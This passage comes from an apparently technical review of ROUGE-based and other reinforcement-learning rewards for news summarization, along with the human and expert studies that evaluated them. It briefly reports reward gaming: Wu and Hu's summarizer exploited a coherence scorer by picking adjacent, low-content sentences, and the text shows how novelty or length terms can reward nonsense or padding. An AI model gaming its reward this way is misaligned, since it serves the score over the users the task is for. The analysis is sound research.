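The other reward, Entail, uses a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The classifier compares each sentence of the machine summary with the whole reference summary, and the reward is the average probability of entailment. Very short sentences can get misleadingly high scores, since they make few claims that could be wrong. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiply the average by a length ratio:

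Entail = average entailment probability · (words in summary / words in reference)

With a 50-word reference, a 10-word summary that averages 0.9 now gets 0.18, while a 50-word summary that averages 0.5 still gets 0.5. But the ratio has no upper limit, so a 90-word summary that averages 0.3 gets 0.54, more than the 50-word one, although its sentences are less well supported. Entail also penalizes true statements that the reference leaves out, because the classifier is not given the article. Pasunuru and Bansal tried using the article instead of the reference, but this worked less well, probably because the classifier had not been trained on such long texts.

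They combined two rewards by training the network on one reward for a small batch of articles, then on the other for the next batch. This avoids having to choose weights for adding the rewards together. But it doesn't make them equally influential, because a reward whose scores differ more between the sampled and greedy summaries still produces larger updates.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Novel four-word sequences |
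|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 | 8.81% |
| ROUGE reward | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 | 10.23% |
| Entail | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 | 10.26% |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 | 9.50% |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 | not reported |

The ROUGE reward raised the share of four-word sequences not found in the article from 8.81% to 10.23%, which is evidence against the claim that ROUGE training increases copying. Pasunuru and Bansal report the increase as statistically significant, but it is small. In a 56-token summary, it amounts to less than one extra novel sequence, or about one extra join between copied passages in every four summaries. See and colleagues' original network, which had the same design and was also trained without the reward, had a rate of 9.72%. That is 0.91 points above the 8.81% baseline, a difference almost two thirds as large as the reward's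 apparent effect.

Pasunuru and Bansal also used only 5,000 articles for reinforcement learning, less than 2% of the data, and ROUGE-1 rose by just 0.58 points. Longer training might have increased or reduced copying by more.

ROUGESal produced the least novel summaries of the three rewards, which Pasunuru and Bansal attribute to its focus on copying important material such as names. It did help the network find that material. Its summaries contained 64.66% of the answers to the dataset's original fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 60.67% for the ROUGE reward and 59.36% for maximum-likelihood training.

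For the human comparison, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 100 articles, each with its reference summary and two unlabelled summaries, one from the network trained with ROUGESal and Entail and one from the network of See and colleagues. On readability, they preferred the new network's summary for 54 articles and the other for 33, with 13 ties. On relevance, the split was 55 to 34, with 11 ties. Each lead is a little over two standard errors, so the preference is probably real.

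The raters saw no summaries from the network whose only reward was ROUGE, or from the ML network that all the others started from. The result shows that reinforcement learning with these rewards, under the mixed objective, can produce summaries that readers prefer to those of a good ML system. We can't tell from it whether the new rewards made the summaries more readable than the ROUGE reward did.

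### A reward for new phrases

Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce addressed copying directly in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018). They kept the network from the 2017 experiment and made two changes.

The first was a separate language model inside the decoder. In the older design, one network had to both find the relevant parts of the article and phrase the summary. Kryściński and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM on the reference summaries alone, so that it learned how they are usually worded. At each step, a gate controls how much of its state the language model passes on. The decoder combines this with its own state and the attention vectors to predict a word from the vocabulary. The model still copies words from the article using the attention weights.

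The second change was a novelty reward, based on the share of the summary's distinct three-word sequences that do not occur in the article:

novelty = (novel sequences / all distinct sequences) · (words in summary / words in reference)

The length ratio has the same purpose as in Entail. Without it, a four-word summary with two novel sequences would get the full score of 1. The ratio reduces that score to 0.08 when the reference has 50 words. The total reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty, and the mixed objective used the usual γ of 0.9984.

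A weight of 0.1 on novelty is enough to reward some word changes that lower ROUGE-L. Suppose a copied summary and its reference are 50 words each, and both rewards range from 0 to 1. Replacing one word in the middle of the summary makes three of its 48 three-word sequences novel, which adds 0.1 × 3/48 = 0.0063 to the total reward. Losing a match subtracts 0.9 × 2/100 = 0.018. The replacement therefore raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a match by less than about 35 percentage points. At a ROUGE-L score of 38, the average word has a 38% chance of matching, so replacing it with nonsense would lower the expected reward only slightly.

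Kryściński and colleagues tested the parts separately on the anonymized validation data.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Novel words | Novel three-word sequences | Novel four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 39.21 | 15.47 | 36.27 | 2.47% | 25.35% | 33.46% |
| ML, language model | 39.43 | 15.68 | 36.45 | 3.36% | 26.06% | 33.57% |
| ROUGE | 41.02 | 16.62 | 38.13 | 2.20% | 24.16% | 32.50% |
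| ROUGE, language model | 41.06 | 16.84 | 38.01 | 2.06% | 19.78% | 26.33% |
| ROUGE and novelty | 40.61 | 15.84 | 38.06 | 3.19% | 39.90% | 50.61% |
| ROUGE and novelty, language model | 40.72 | 15.95 | 38.14 | 3.49% | 37.31% | 46.85% |

Here the ROUGE reward increased copying. It lowered the rate of novel four-word sequences by 0.96 points in the network without the language model and by 7.24 points in the network with it. Under the ROUGE reward, the network with the language model copied the most, even though the language model was supposed to encourage paraphrase.

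The two groups' results may differ because their networks copied different amounts to begin with. Pasunuru and Bansal's ML network already copied almost everything, so a reward for copying could change little. The Salesforce network copied much less, partly because its training data specified copying only for names, numbers and words outside the vocabulary. A third of its four-word sequences were novel, so it had room to copy more. But this comparison uses single runs on different versions of the dataset, and two of the three differences are small.

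Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, also found less copying when they trained the pretrained summarizer PEGASUS with both a ROUGE-L reward and maximum likelihood. On CNN/Daily Mail and two other datasets, the model's summaries contained more novel sequences on average than those of a version trained with maximum likelihood alone. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that a ROUGE reward makes summaries more extractive.

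### What the novelty cost

Adding the novelty reward to the ROUGE reward raised the novel four-word rate by 18.11 points without the language model and by 20.52 points with it. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.41 and 0.34 points, respectively. ROUGE-2 fell more, by 0.78 and 0.89 points, as one would expect if new phrasing breaks up matching word pairs. ROUGE-L, which was still part of the reward, hardly changed. All three scores remained above those of the ML networks.

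On the plain-text test set, the final network scored 40.19 on ROUGE-1, 17.38 on ROUGE-2 and 37.52 on ROUGE-L. In its summaries, 39.47% of four-word sequences were novel, about four times the rate for See and colleagues' network but half the 80.02% that Kryściński and colleagues counted in the references. On anonymized text, the rate was 47.13%, compared with 29.27% for the Salesforce network trained with the mixed objective in 2017.

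Other ways of raising novelty lowered ROUGE more. In *A More Abstractive Summarization Model*, a short project report, Chakraborty, Li and Chakraborty (2019) added a penalty for copying words that were already in the vocabulary. This moved the novelty rates more than halfway to those of the references, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 35.67. They did not use a ROUGE reward, and that reward may have kept the drop small at Salesforce.

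Five people then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10. The comparison included SumGAN, a summarizer trained partly to produce summaries that a second network would misclassify as human-written.

| System | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 6.76 ± 0.17 | 6.73 ± 0.17 |
| SumGAN | 6.79 ± 0.16 | 6.74 ± 0.16 |
| ROUGE and novelty, language model | 6.35 ± 0.19 | 6.63 ± 0.18 |

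The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The new network scored 0.41 points lower on readability than See and colleagues' system, a gap of about three standard errors, while the difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Kryściński and colleagues describe the readability as slightly inferior, which is fair, although in their abstract they call the results comparable to the state of the art. The cause can't be determined from the ratings, because the older systems differ from the new one in architecture as well as training, and no one rated the Salesforce network without the novelty reward or without the language model.

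### Is a novel summary a better one?

Novelty counts sequences that are missing from the article, whatever the reason. Kryściński and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude baseline that inserted random words into the ML network's summaries. The insertions raised the share of novel words from 2.47% to 3.12%, close to the 3.19% reached by the network trained on ROUGE and novelty without the language model. The baseline's ROUGE-1 was two points lower than that network's, so the reward had achieved something that random words did not, but novelty alone is not enough to distinguish them.

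The reward increased novelty largely by combining the article's own words in new ways. Without the language model, it added about one new word per 100. A new word can belong to at most three three-word sequences, so new words explain roughly 3 points of the 15.74-point rise in novel three-word sequences. The new combinations may include both skilful compressions and awkward joins.

In the printed example, two of the final network's four sentences about a police shooting in Boston begin with "new:", apparently a label that CNN puts on updated highlights. Adding the label creates novel word sequences at the start of a sentence without paraphrasing anything.

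Using the human ratings from the 2017 Salesforce experiment, Scialom and colleagues found that summaries with higher novelty scores were rated slightly less readable and less relevant, with rank correlations of −0.13 and −0.10. This is weak evidence against paraphrasing, because a third of the rated summaries came from the network trained on ROUGE alone, which produced fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." that are hard to read and may also be novel. The novelty score also includes the length ratio, so a rambling summary would have counted as more novel.

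People may well like good paraphrase. Chakraborty and colleagues showed 15 people five texts, each with an abstractive and an extractive reference summary, and 66.7% of the choices favoured the abstractive one. The sample is tiny, and the reference summaries had none of the errors that a network makes when rewording an article.

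## Using ROUGE only to choose sentences

Chen and Bansal split summarization between two networks, an extractor that picks sentences from the article and a rewriter that shortens each of them. When they trained the extractor on ROUGE, they kept the rewriter's weights fixed so that the reward would not affect its wording. They chose this design partly because of the fluency problems that Paulus and colleagues had reported.

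### One training step

The extractor computes a vector for each article sentence, then picks sentences one at a time, based partly on its earlier picks. The rewriter is an ordinary encoder-decoder with attention and a copy mechanism, and it takes only one sentence at a time as input.

Chen and Bansal first train both networks by maximum likelihood. The dataset doesn't mark which article sentences a summary draws on, so they match each reference sentence to the article sentence with the highest ROUGE-L recall. The extractor learns to pick these article sentences, and the rewriter learns to turn each one into the matching reference sentence. ROUGE helps choose the rewriter's training examples, but it isn't part of the rewriter's loss.

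Reinforcement learning then trains only the extractor. The extractor samples a sentence, and the rewriter shortens it. The reward is the ROUGE-L F1 between the shortened sentence and the reference sentence in the same position, so the first pick is compared with the first reference sentence. Picks beyond the last reference sentence receive a reward of zero. The extractor can choose to stop at any point, and the reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the complete summary.

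A third network, the critic, supplies the baseline. At each pick it estimates the total reward still to come, with a discount of 5% for every step of delay. Suppose the reference has two sentences, the two picks earn 0.40 and 0.30, and stopping earns 0.45. The total for the first pick is

0.40 + 0.95 · 0.30 + 0.95² · 0.45 = 1.09

If the critic had estimated 1.00, the first pick did better than expected and training makes it more probable. At an estimate of 1.20, training would make it less probable. (The actual training also rescales these totals within each batch.)

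The stop reward discourages padding once every reference sentence has been paired with a pick. If stopping now would earn 0.45, a further pick increases the total reward only if it raises the summary's ROUGE-1 above 47.4, because the stop reward then arrives one step later and is multiplied by 0.95. While reference sentences remain, however, the extractor can learn to include a sentence that lowers the whole summary's score. Suppose one reference sentence is left, and a weak pick would earn 0.15 but lower the final ROUGE-1 from 45 to 40. Picking it and then stopping earns 0.15 + 0.95 · 0.40 = 0.53, which is more than the 0.45 for stopping immediately.

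Chen and Bansal also tried training the rewriter with reinforcement learning, but overall ROUGE did not improve. They thought this was most likely because rewarding each sentence separately can add repetition between sentences.

### Poor selection and poor flow

The frozen rewriter makes it hard to raise the score with fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." The extractor can choose and order four sentences from an average 39-sentence article in about two million ways. A network that writes 56 words from a vocabulary of 30,000 has far more possible outputs, including broken text. The extractor could still learn to pick sentences that the rewriter happens to turn into high-scoring nonsense, but training the extractor doesn't change how the rewriter handles a given sentence.

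An extractor trained with ROUGE can still choose redundant sentences. Chen and Bansal print a summary of an article about the Oxford women's rowing team, whom a lifeboat crew rescued from the Thames. The first sentence reports the rescue, and the fourth repeats it in other words, because the article contains two sentences with nearly the same content. During reinforcement learning the extractor cannot pick the same sentence twice, but it can pick two that mean the same thing.

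The reward for each position can also be misleading. The third sentence in the final version of this summary is identical to the second sentence of the reference: "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford 's base". It would earn a reward of 1 in second place, but it earns about 0.12 in third, where the reward compares it with a reference sentence about wind and tide. The reward pushes the extractor towards the reference's order, but doesn't check whether one sentence follows sensibly from another.

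The rewriter can't repair the flow either, because it has no access to the other sentences. If it receives a sentence that begins with "he", its input doesn't show whether the summary has already introduced the man. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) classifies such faults in summaries made of copied sentences. The person a pronoun referred to can be missing from the summary, or the pronoun can appear to refer to someone else. One example summary opens with "that's why" and never gives the reason.

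### Scores and a close human comparison

| Plain-text CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor and rewriter, ML | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 |
| Extractor trained on ROUGE | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 |
| The same, with reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 |
| Extractor alone, ML | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 |
| Extractor alone, trained on ROUGE | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 |

The reward raised ROUGE-1 by 1.66 points and ROUGE-2 by 1.49. When Paulus and colleagues trained a whole network on ROUGE, ROUGE-2 rose only a third as much as ROUGE-1. Here the reward doesn't train the rewriter that produces the words, so it makes sense that the two scores rose together. But part of the gain made up for a weak starting model. A simpler extractor, which scores the sentences in one pass instead of picking them in sequence, reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.30 with the same kind of rewriter and no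 reinforcement learning.

Reranking added another 0.84 points without any reward. The program keeps up to five versions of each rewritten sentence, tries the combinations (625 for a four-sentence summary) and picks the one with the fewest repeated word pairs. In the rowing example, reranking shortened the second account of the rescue but couldn't remove it.

For the human comparison, Chen and Bansal showed each of 100 test articles to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, along with the reference and two unlabelled summaries. One came from their full system with reranking and the other from the network of See and colleagues.

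| 300 judgements | Chose new system | Chose See and colleagues | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 133 | 128 | 39 |
| Relevance | 137 | 120 | 43 |

Chen and Bansal conclude that their system is better on both readability and relevance, but they report no significance test for these judgements. The lead of five on readability is 0.3 standard errors and the lead of 17 on relevance is 1.1, so either could easily be due to chance.

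The readability result is still evidence against a large loss. If the 300 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new system's lead would run from about −9 to +12 percentage points. The real interval is wider because three workers judged each article. But a loss like the one at Salesforce would have been obvious, since with a gap of 2.58 points on a ten-point scale and a standard deviation of 2, the worse system would lose about four comparisons in five.

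The study can't show that the ROUGE reward itself left readability unchanged, because nobody rated the same two networks before reinforcement learning. The argument that it did rests mostly on the design.

### A reward for coherence

In *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Hu (2018) tried to directly improve the flow between sentences. Their purely extractive summarizer goes through the article in order and decides whether to keep each sentence.

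They first trained a separate network to score how well one sentence follows another, from −1 to 1. It needed no human labels. Each training example consisted of a sentence A from a news article, the sentence B⁺ that came next, and another sentence B⁻ from the same article, fewer than nine sentences away from B⁺. The loss was

max(0, 1 + score(A, B⁻) − score(A, B⁺))

which is zero only if the true next sentence scores at least one point higher. In one example, A introduces a photographer called Terry. The next sentence, "He got his first big break in 1994…", scores 0.99, and a later one about his music videos scores 0.52, so the loss is 0.53. Taking B⁻ from nearby made the task harder, because the network couldn't succeed by recognizing a change of topic.

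On about 23,000 test pairs, the network gave the true next sentence the higher score 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mistakes in the data caused some of the apparent errors. In one case, the sentence labeled as next was a photo caption, and the network correctly scored the sentence after it higher.

The summarizer's reward was a weighted sum of the three ROUGE scores plus λ times the coherence scores of neighbouring sentences in the summary. When λ was 0.1 or 1, the summarizer learned to pick consecutive sentences with little important content, and ROUGE fell quickly. This gamed the coherence score, because the scoring network had learned to give high scores to sentences that were adjacent in the article. When λ was 0.005, the coherence reward had almost no effect, so Wu and Hu settled on 0.01.

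With this setting ROUGE-1 was 40.95, compared with 41.25 for ROUGE alone and 37.75 before reinforcement learning. Three volunteers then compared summaries from the two reinforced versions on 50 articles, ranking the better one 1 and the worse one 2, or both 1 if they were equally good.

| Average rank (lower is better) | ROUGE alone | ROUGE and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 1.183 | 1.125 |
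| Coherence | 1.325 | 1.092 |
| Overall | 1.492 | 1.209 |

Because ties count as 1, the amount by which each average exceeds 1 is the share of comparisons lost. On coherence, the version trained on ROUGE alone lost 32.5% of the comparisons, the other version lost 9.2%, and the rest were ties. That difference is about four standard errors if the judgements were independent, and more than two even if the three volunteers always agreed. The difference in informativeness is only about one standard error.

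This is a cleaner test than Chen and Bansal's, because the two versions differ only in their reward. It shows that a summary made entirely of journalists' sentences can still read badly when ROUGE alone has guided the selection. In the printed example, the ROUGE-only version's summary opens with "That's according to one researcher who travelled to the country", so the reader can't tell what the researcher said or which country it was. The other version begins with the preceding sentence, about the earthquake in Nepal, and then gives this one. But the volunteers didn't rate the summarizer's output from before reinforcement learning, so the ROUGE reward may not have caused the poor flow.

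### Refresh: rewarding the whole selection

Another weakness of rewarding sentences one by one, according to Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), is that it doesn't match the evaluation, which scores the complete summary. In *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, they instead used the ROUGE score of the whole summary as the reward.

A sentence can score well on its own and still be left out of the best combinations. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, scored the sentences of an article about the chikungunya virus separately and in combination, using the average of the three ROUGE scores. A long sentence on where the virus occurs scored 35.6 alone, the second highest of the sentences they list, but it appears in none of the five best combinations. The best combination includes "Other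 states have also reported cases of Chikungunya", which scores only 13.4 alone.

Their system, Refresh, therefore learns from whole selections of sentences. For each training article, Narayan and colleagues take the ten sentences with the highest individual ROUGE scores, form all combinations of up to three sentences for CNN or four for the Daily Mail, and keep the best 5 or 15 combinations. Training samples one of these and raises its probability in proportion to its ROUGE score. Since the network trains only on high-scoring selections, the method is close to maximum likelihood with several correct answers instead of one.

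Refresh scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, barely above the 39.6 that Narayan and colleagues measured for the opening sentences of the article, but people saw a much larger difference. Five participants ranked four summaries of each of 20 articles by informativeness and fluency together. They put the human-written highlights first 39% of the time, Refresh 35%, the network of See and colleagues 14% and the opening sentences 11%. In a second test, people read only a machine summary and then answered questions about the highlights. They got 66% right with Refresh, 36% with the opening sentences and 29% with See and colleagues' summaries.

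Both tests used the same 20 articles, so a sample that happened to suit Refresh would have helped it in both. Neither test included a version of Refresh trained without ROUGE. Even so, the differences between Refresh and the two other machine systems were significant at p < 0.01, and nothing in the results suggests that readers disliked the sentences Refresh selected after training on ROUGE.

### A higher score and a lower rating

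A year later, human raters clearly preferred Refresh to Chen and Bansal's extractor, although Refresh had a lower ROUGE score. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) reported this comparison in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, where they tested their own extractive system, which used a reward learned from human ratings. Five people rated the overall quality of summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. They were asked to consider whether each summary was concise and had the important information.

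| System | ROUGE-1 | Tokens | Rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| Chen and Bansal, extractor alone | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The order by rating is the reverse of the order by ROUGE-1. The new system's lead over Refresh has a p-value of 0.0088, and the p-values for the other two differences are far below 0.01. The 0.61-point gap between Refresh and the extractor is large for a three-point scale. It would be more than two standard errors even with only 30 independent ratings per system and the widest possible spread.

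The raters saw the extractor's sentences before any rewriting, and the instructions didn't mention fluency. The low rating therefore reflects which sentences the extractor chose, and doesn't contradict the near-tie on readability in the earlier study. It doesn't show that ROUGE is a poor reward either, because Refresh was also trained on ROUGE. The two systems differ in their networks and in whether the reward applies to single sentences or to the whole selection, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

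Böhm and colleagues give redundancy as one reason for the low rating. Four of the extractor's 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and these four averaged only 1.2. But if all 30 averaged 1.66, the other 26 averaged 1.73, which is still more than half a point below Refresh, so most of the gap must have another cause.

Böhm and colleagues also compared two versions of the full system on 20 articles. Both used the same frozen rewriter, but one extractor was trained on ROUGE and the other on the learned reward. Three raters, this time also considering grammar and faithfulness to the article, gave the ROUGE version 1.75 and the learned-reward version 2.20 (p = 0.0057). Six summaries from the ROUGE version had redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned-reward version. This is better evidence that a ROUGE reward can lead to worse selection, although they also limited the length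 of the learned-reward version's summaries, which may have removed some of the redundancy.

The rewriter also made mistakes. One article said that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Using ROUGE only to choose sentences doesn't prevent the errors that a network trained by maximum likelihood makes when rewriting them.

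### How much length explains

Böhm and colleagues believe that the extractor had the higher ROUGE score because its summaries were on average 11 tokens longer than those of Refresh. They cite *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), which found that as the same method produces longer summaries, ROUGE F1 rises steeply and then slowly declines. Summaries made of randomly chosen article sentences gained five ROUGE-1 points from length alone, scoring 24.5 at 43 words, 28.8 at 71 words and 29.6 at 82.

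But most of that gain comes at shorter lengths than these. Random summaries also scored 29.6 at 85 words, so scores barely change with length around the length of Refresh's summaries. Length would explain the extractor's whole lead only if random summaries reached about 30.7 at 94.5 words, which is possible but seems unlikely. The extractor probably did match the references somewhat better than Refresh, even though readers thought its summaries were worse.

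Length matters more in comparisons between short and long summaries. Sun and colleagues suggest dividing each system's ROUGE score by that of random sentences of the same average length. The lead-3 baseline's 85-word summaries score 40.1 on ROUGE-1, and the 62-word summaries from See and colleagues' network score 39.2. After the division, the network is ahead, at 1.40 to 1.35. Abstractive systems therefore had trouble beating lead-3 partly because their summaries were shorter.

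Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, later confirmed the length bias with newer summarizers. To remove the effect of quality, they shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for a different article. Longer summaries still got higher ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/Daily Mail. Moving a summary up by a tenth of the length ranking raised its ROUGE-1 score by 0.46 points on average and lowered its BERTScore by 0.42.

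Human ratings can have the same bias. When Sun and colleagues showed people the opening sentences of articles, cut to different lengths, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 out of 7 at a 50-word limit to 5.22 at a 110-word limit. Verbosity ratings showed no clear trend. If the raters in Böhm and colleagues' study had the same preference, the extra length should have helped the extractor they rated lowest, unless the instruction to value conciseness outweighed that preference.

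## Expert ratings of the same systems side by side

The human studies of these systems used different raters, scales and rival summaries, so their results were not directly comparable. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected the output of 16 neural summarizers and had the same people rate every system's summaries of 100 random articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set. Five of the systems had been trained with a reward that included ROUGE.

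### Four qualities and two groups of raters

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts rated each summary. The experts had all written about summarization, two of them in conference papers and one in a senior thesis. Everyone scored four qualities from 1 to 5:

- Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another.
- Consistency is whether the article supports everything in the summary.
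- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, so fragments and missing words lower it.
- Relevance is whether the summary has the important content and leaves out the rest.

In most earlier studies, raters scored only readability and relevance. A readability score can fail to show that a summary has good sentences in a bad order. In the expert ratings here, such a summary would score high on fluency and low on coherence.

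Agreement was 0.49 among the workers and 0.41 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, and their agreement rose to 0.71. They could see each other's scores during this review, so some of the increase may come from experts deferring to their colleagues.

The workers' and experts' average scores were almost uncorrelated. In one summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, a sentence ends "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, because it was badly written but accurate. The workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, and their four scores were all within 0.4 points of each other, so they may have scored their overall impression instead of judging each quality separately.

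Much of the earlier evidence came from Mechanical Turk. Careless rating is unlikely to have produced the 2.58-point readability gap in the Salesforce experiment, but it could produce a near-tie between two systems whose summaries really differ.

### The systems with a ROUGE reward

The table compares expert ratings of five systems with those of See and colleagues' network, which was trained by maximum likelihood (ML) alone. Four of the five appeared earlier in this report: the systems of Chen and Bansal, Pasunuru and Bansal, and Wu and Hu, and the Salesforce network with the novelty reward. The fifth, BanditSum (2018), is an extractive system.

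| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues (ML) | 39.21 | 35.99 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Salesforce, novelty reward | 39.85 | 37.30 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| Chen and Bansal | 40.57 | 38.06 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 40.16 | 36.79 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| BanditSum | 41.37 | 37.59 | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
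| Wu and Hu | 40.88 | 37.19 | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| Lead-3 | 39.94 | 36.06 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Human-written reference | – | – | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

All five have higher ROUGE scores than See and colleagues' network, but the experts put two of them clearly below it.

The Salesforce network scores lower on all four qualities. The gaps in coherence, consistency and fluency are more than three standard errors, even assuming the widest spread of scores a five-point scale allows. In the original study, it trailed See and colleagues' network by only 0.41 points out of 10 on readability. Its low consistency is plausible because it was rewarded for new word sequences, and joining words from different parts of an article can easily produce a false statement. Kryściński was a lead author of both papers, so professional rivalry can't explain the result.

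Chen and Bansal's system matches See and colleagues' on consistency and relevance but scores slightly lower on fluency and 0.91 points lower on coherence. The workers in the original study had found the two systems about equally readable. The experts' separate scores for each quality suggest that most of the sentences were acceptable but did not fit together well. One would expect this from a system that rewrites each sentence without access to the others.

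Pasunuru and Bansal's network scores higher than See and colleagues' on every quality, by 0.28 points on relevance and by less on the others. The relevance lead is about two standard errors if scores have a standard deviation of 1 across articles. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a fair test of the reward, because the two networks share a basic design. Two other rated networks also extend that design, and Fabbri and colleagues describe neither as using reinforcement learning. These two score up to 0.30 points higher than See and colleagues' network on consistency, but at most 0.12 higher on relevance. Other changes to the network can therefore easily account for Pasunuru and Bansal's 0.17-point lead on consistency, while the reward may explain some of their lead on relevance.

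Wu and Hu's extractive system has the best ratings of the five for coherence and relevance. Their coherence reward may not be the reason, because the experts may have read summaries from the version trained without it. Fabbri and colleagues describe the system as using both the ROUGE and coherence rewards, but they generally chose the version of each model with the highest ROUGE-L. *Neural Text Summarization*, which has several of the same authors, lists Wu and Hu's output with a ROUGE-1 of 41.25, which is the published score of the version trained on ROUGE alone. The version with the coherence reward scored 40.95. The summaries also averaged 100 tokens, compared with 64 for See and colleagues' system, so they had more room for relevant content.

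BanditSum scores higher than See and colleagues' system on consistency and relevance and ties with it on the rest. Its ratings are almost the same as those of NeuSum, an extractive system trained without reinforcement learning, differing by at most 0.07 points. Training a sentence selector on ROUGE evidently doesn't have to harm its summaries.

These ratings don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the systems also differ in architecture and the experts never rated any of the five beside its own version from before reinforcement learning. The set also lacks the most important case, a network that writes its own words and trains on ROUGE alone. Chen and Bansal kept their rewriter out of the reward training, and the other two groups with abstractive systems kept the ML loss in the objective. The 2017 Salesforce networks are missing too, so the experts saw no summaries like those that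 had received 4.18 and 2.14 for readability.

Experts rated the human-written highlights, which serve as the references for ROUGE, below the lead-3 baseline (the first three sentences of the article) on all four qualities. Some highlights include advertisements for other pages ("click here for the latest manchester united news"), which the experts treated as unsupported by the article. Others read badly because they are separate bullet points run together. A network that reproduced every reference would score 100 on ROUGE, but these experts would still prefer the lead-3 summaries, which score about 40.

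### Correlation across systems

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes two ways to compare a metric with human judgement. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the articles, then compares the averages. A summary-level correlation compares the scores of different summaries of the same article, then averages the results over all the articles.

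Fabbri and colleagues report system-level correlations as Kendall's τ. This is the number of system pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs (with a small correction for ties). A τ of 0.5 means that the metric orders 75% of the pairs as the raters do, and a τ of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

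| Kendall's τ with expert ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

ROUGE-1 is moderately useful, ordering about 76% of the pairs of systems correctly for fluency and 71% for relevance. ROUGE-L, the usual reward in the 2017 to 2019 experiments, is the worst of the three ROUGE scores on every quality and orders only 54% of the pairs correctly for coherence. Counting repeated word pairs, which requires no reference, works better than any of the three for coherence (−0.38) and relevance (−0.46). These ROUGE scores also benefited from 11 references per article, while the training reward used one.

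Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the high figures for consistency arise because most of the systems copy heavily. Copied text is usually true to the article and shares long phrases with the reference, so the figures probably have little to do with checking facts. Systems with more novel word pairs did get lower consistency ratings (τ = −0.54).

Easy comparisons also inflate system-level correlations. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, used the experts' relevance ratings and found a τ of 0.45 for ROUGE over all pairs of systems. When they kept only the pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, the average improvement reported in recent papers on this dataset, τ fell to 0.08. About a fifth of the 120 pairs among the 16 systems were this close, so ROUGE ranked about 13 pairs in the same order as the experts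 and about 11 in the opposite order. On a second set of ratings, τ fell from 0.73 to zero.

Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may be too few pairs and ratings to draw a firm conclusion about such small differences. Even the ordinary correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 in the expert data ran from −0.09 to 0.84 before they narrowed it by scoring every system on the whole test set. Still, a gain like the 0.58 ROUGE-1 points that Pasunuru and Bansal got from their ROUGE reward is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement.

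### Correlation across single summaries

Most published correlations for individual summaries are lower, such as the 0.12 to 0.18 that Scialom and colleagues found in the 2017 Salesforce ratings.

Böhm and colleagues used a larger collection, with five summaries for each of 500 articles, including output from the ML and mixed Salesforce networks. The three kinds of ROUGE had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 with workers' ratings of overall quality. Böhm and colleagues also defined a good summary as one rated at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and among the top two of the five for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE met this standard.

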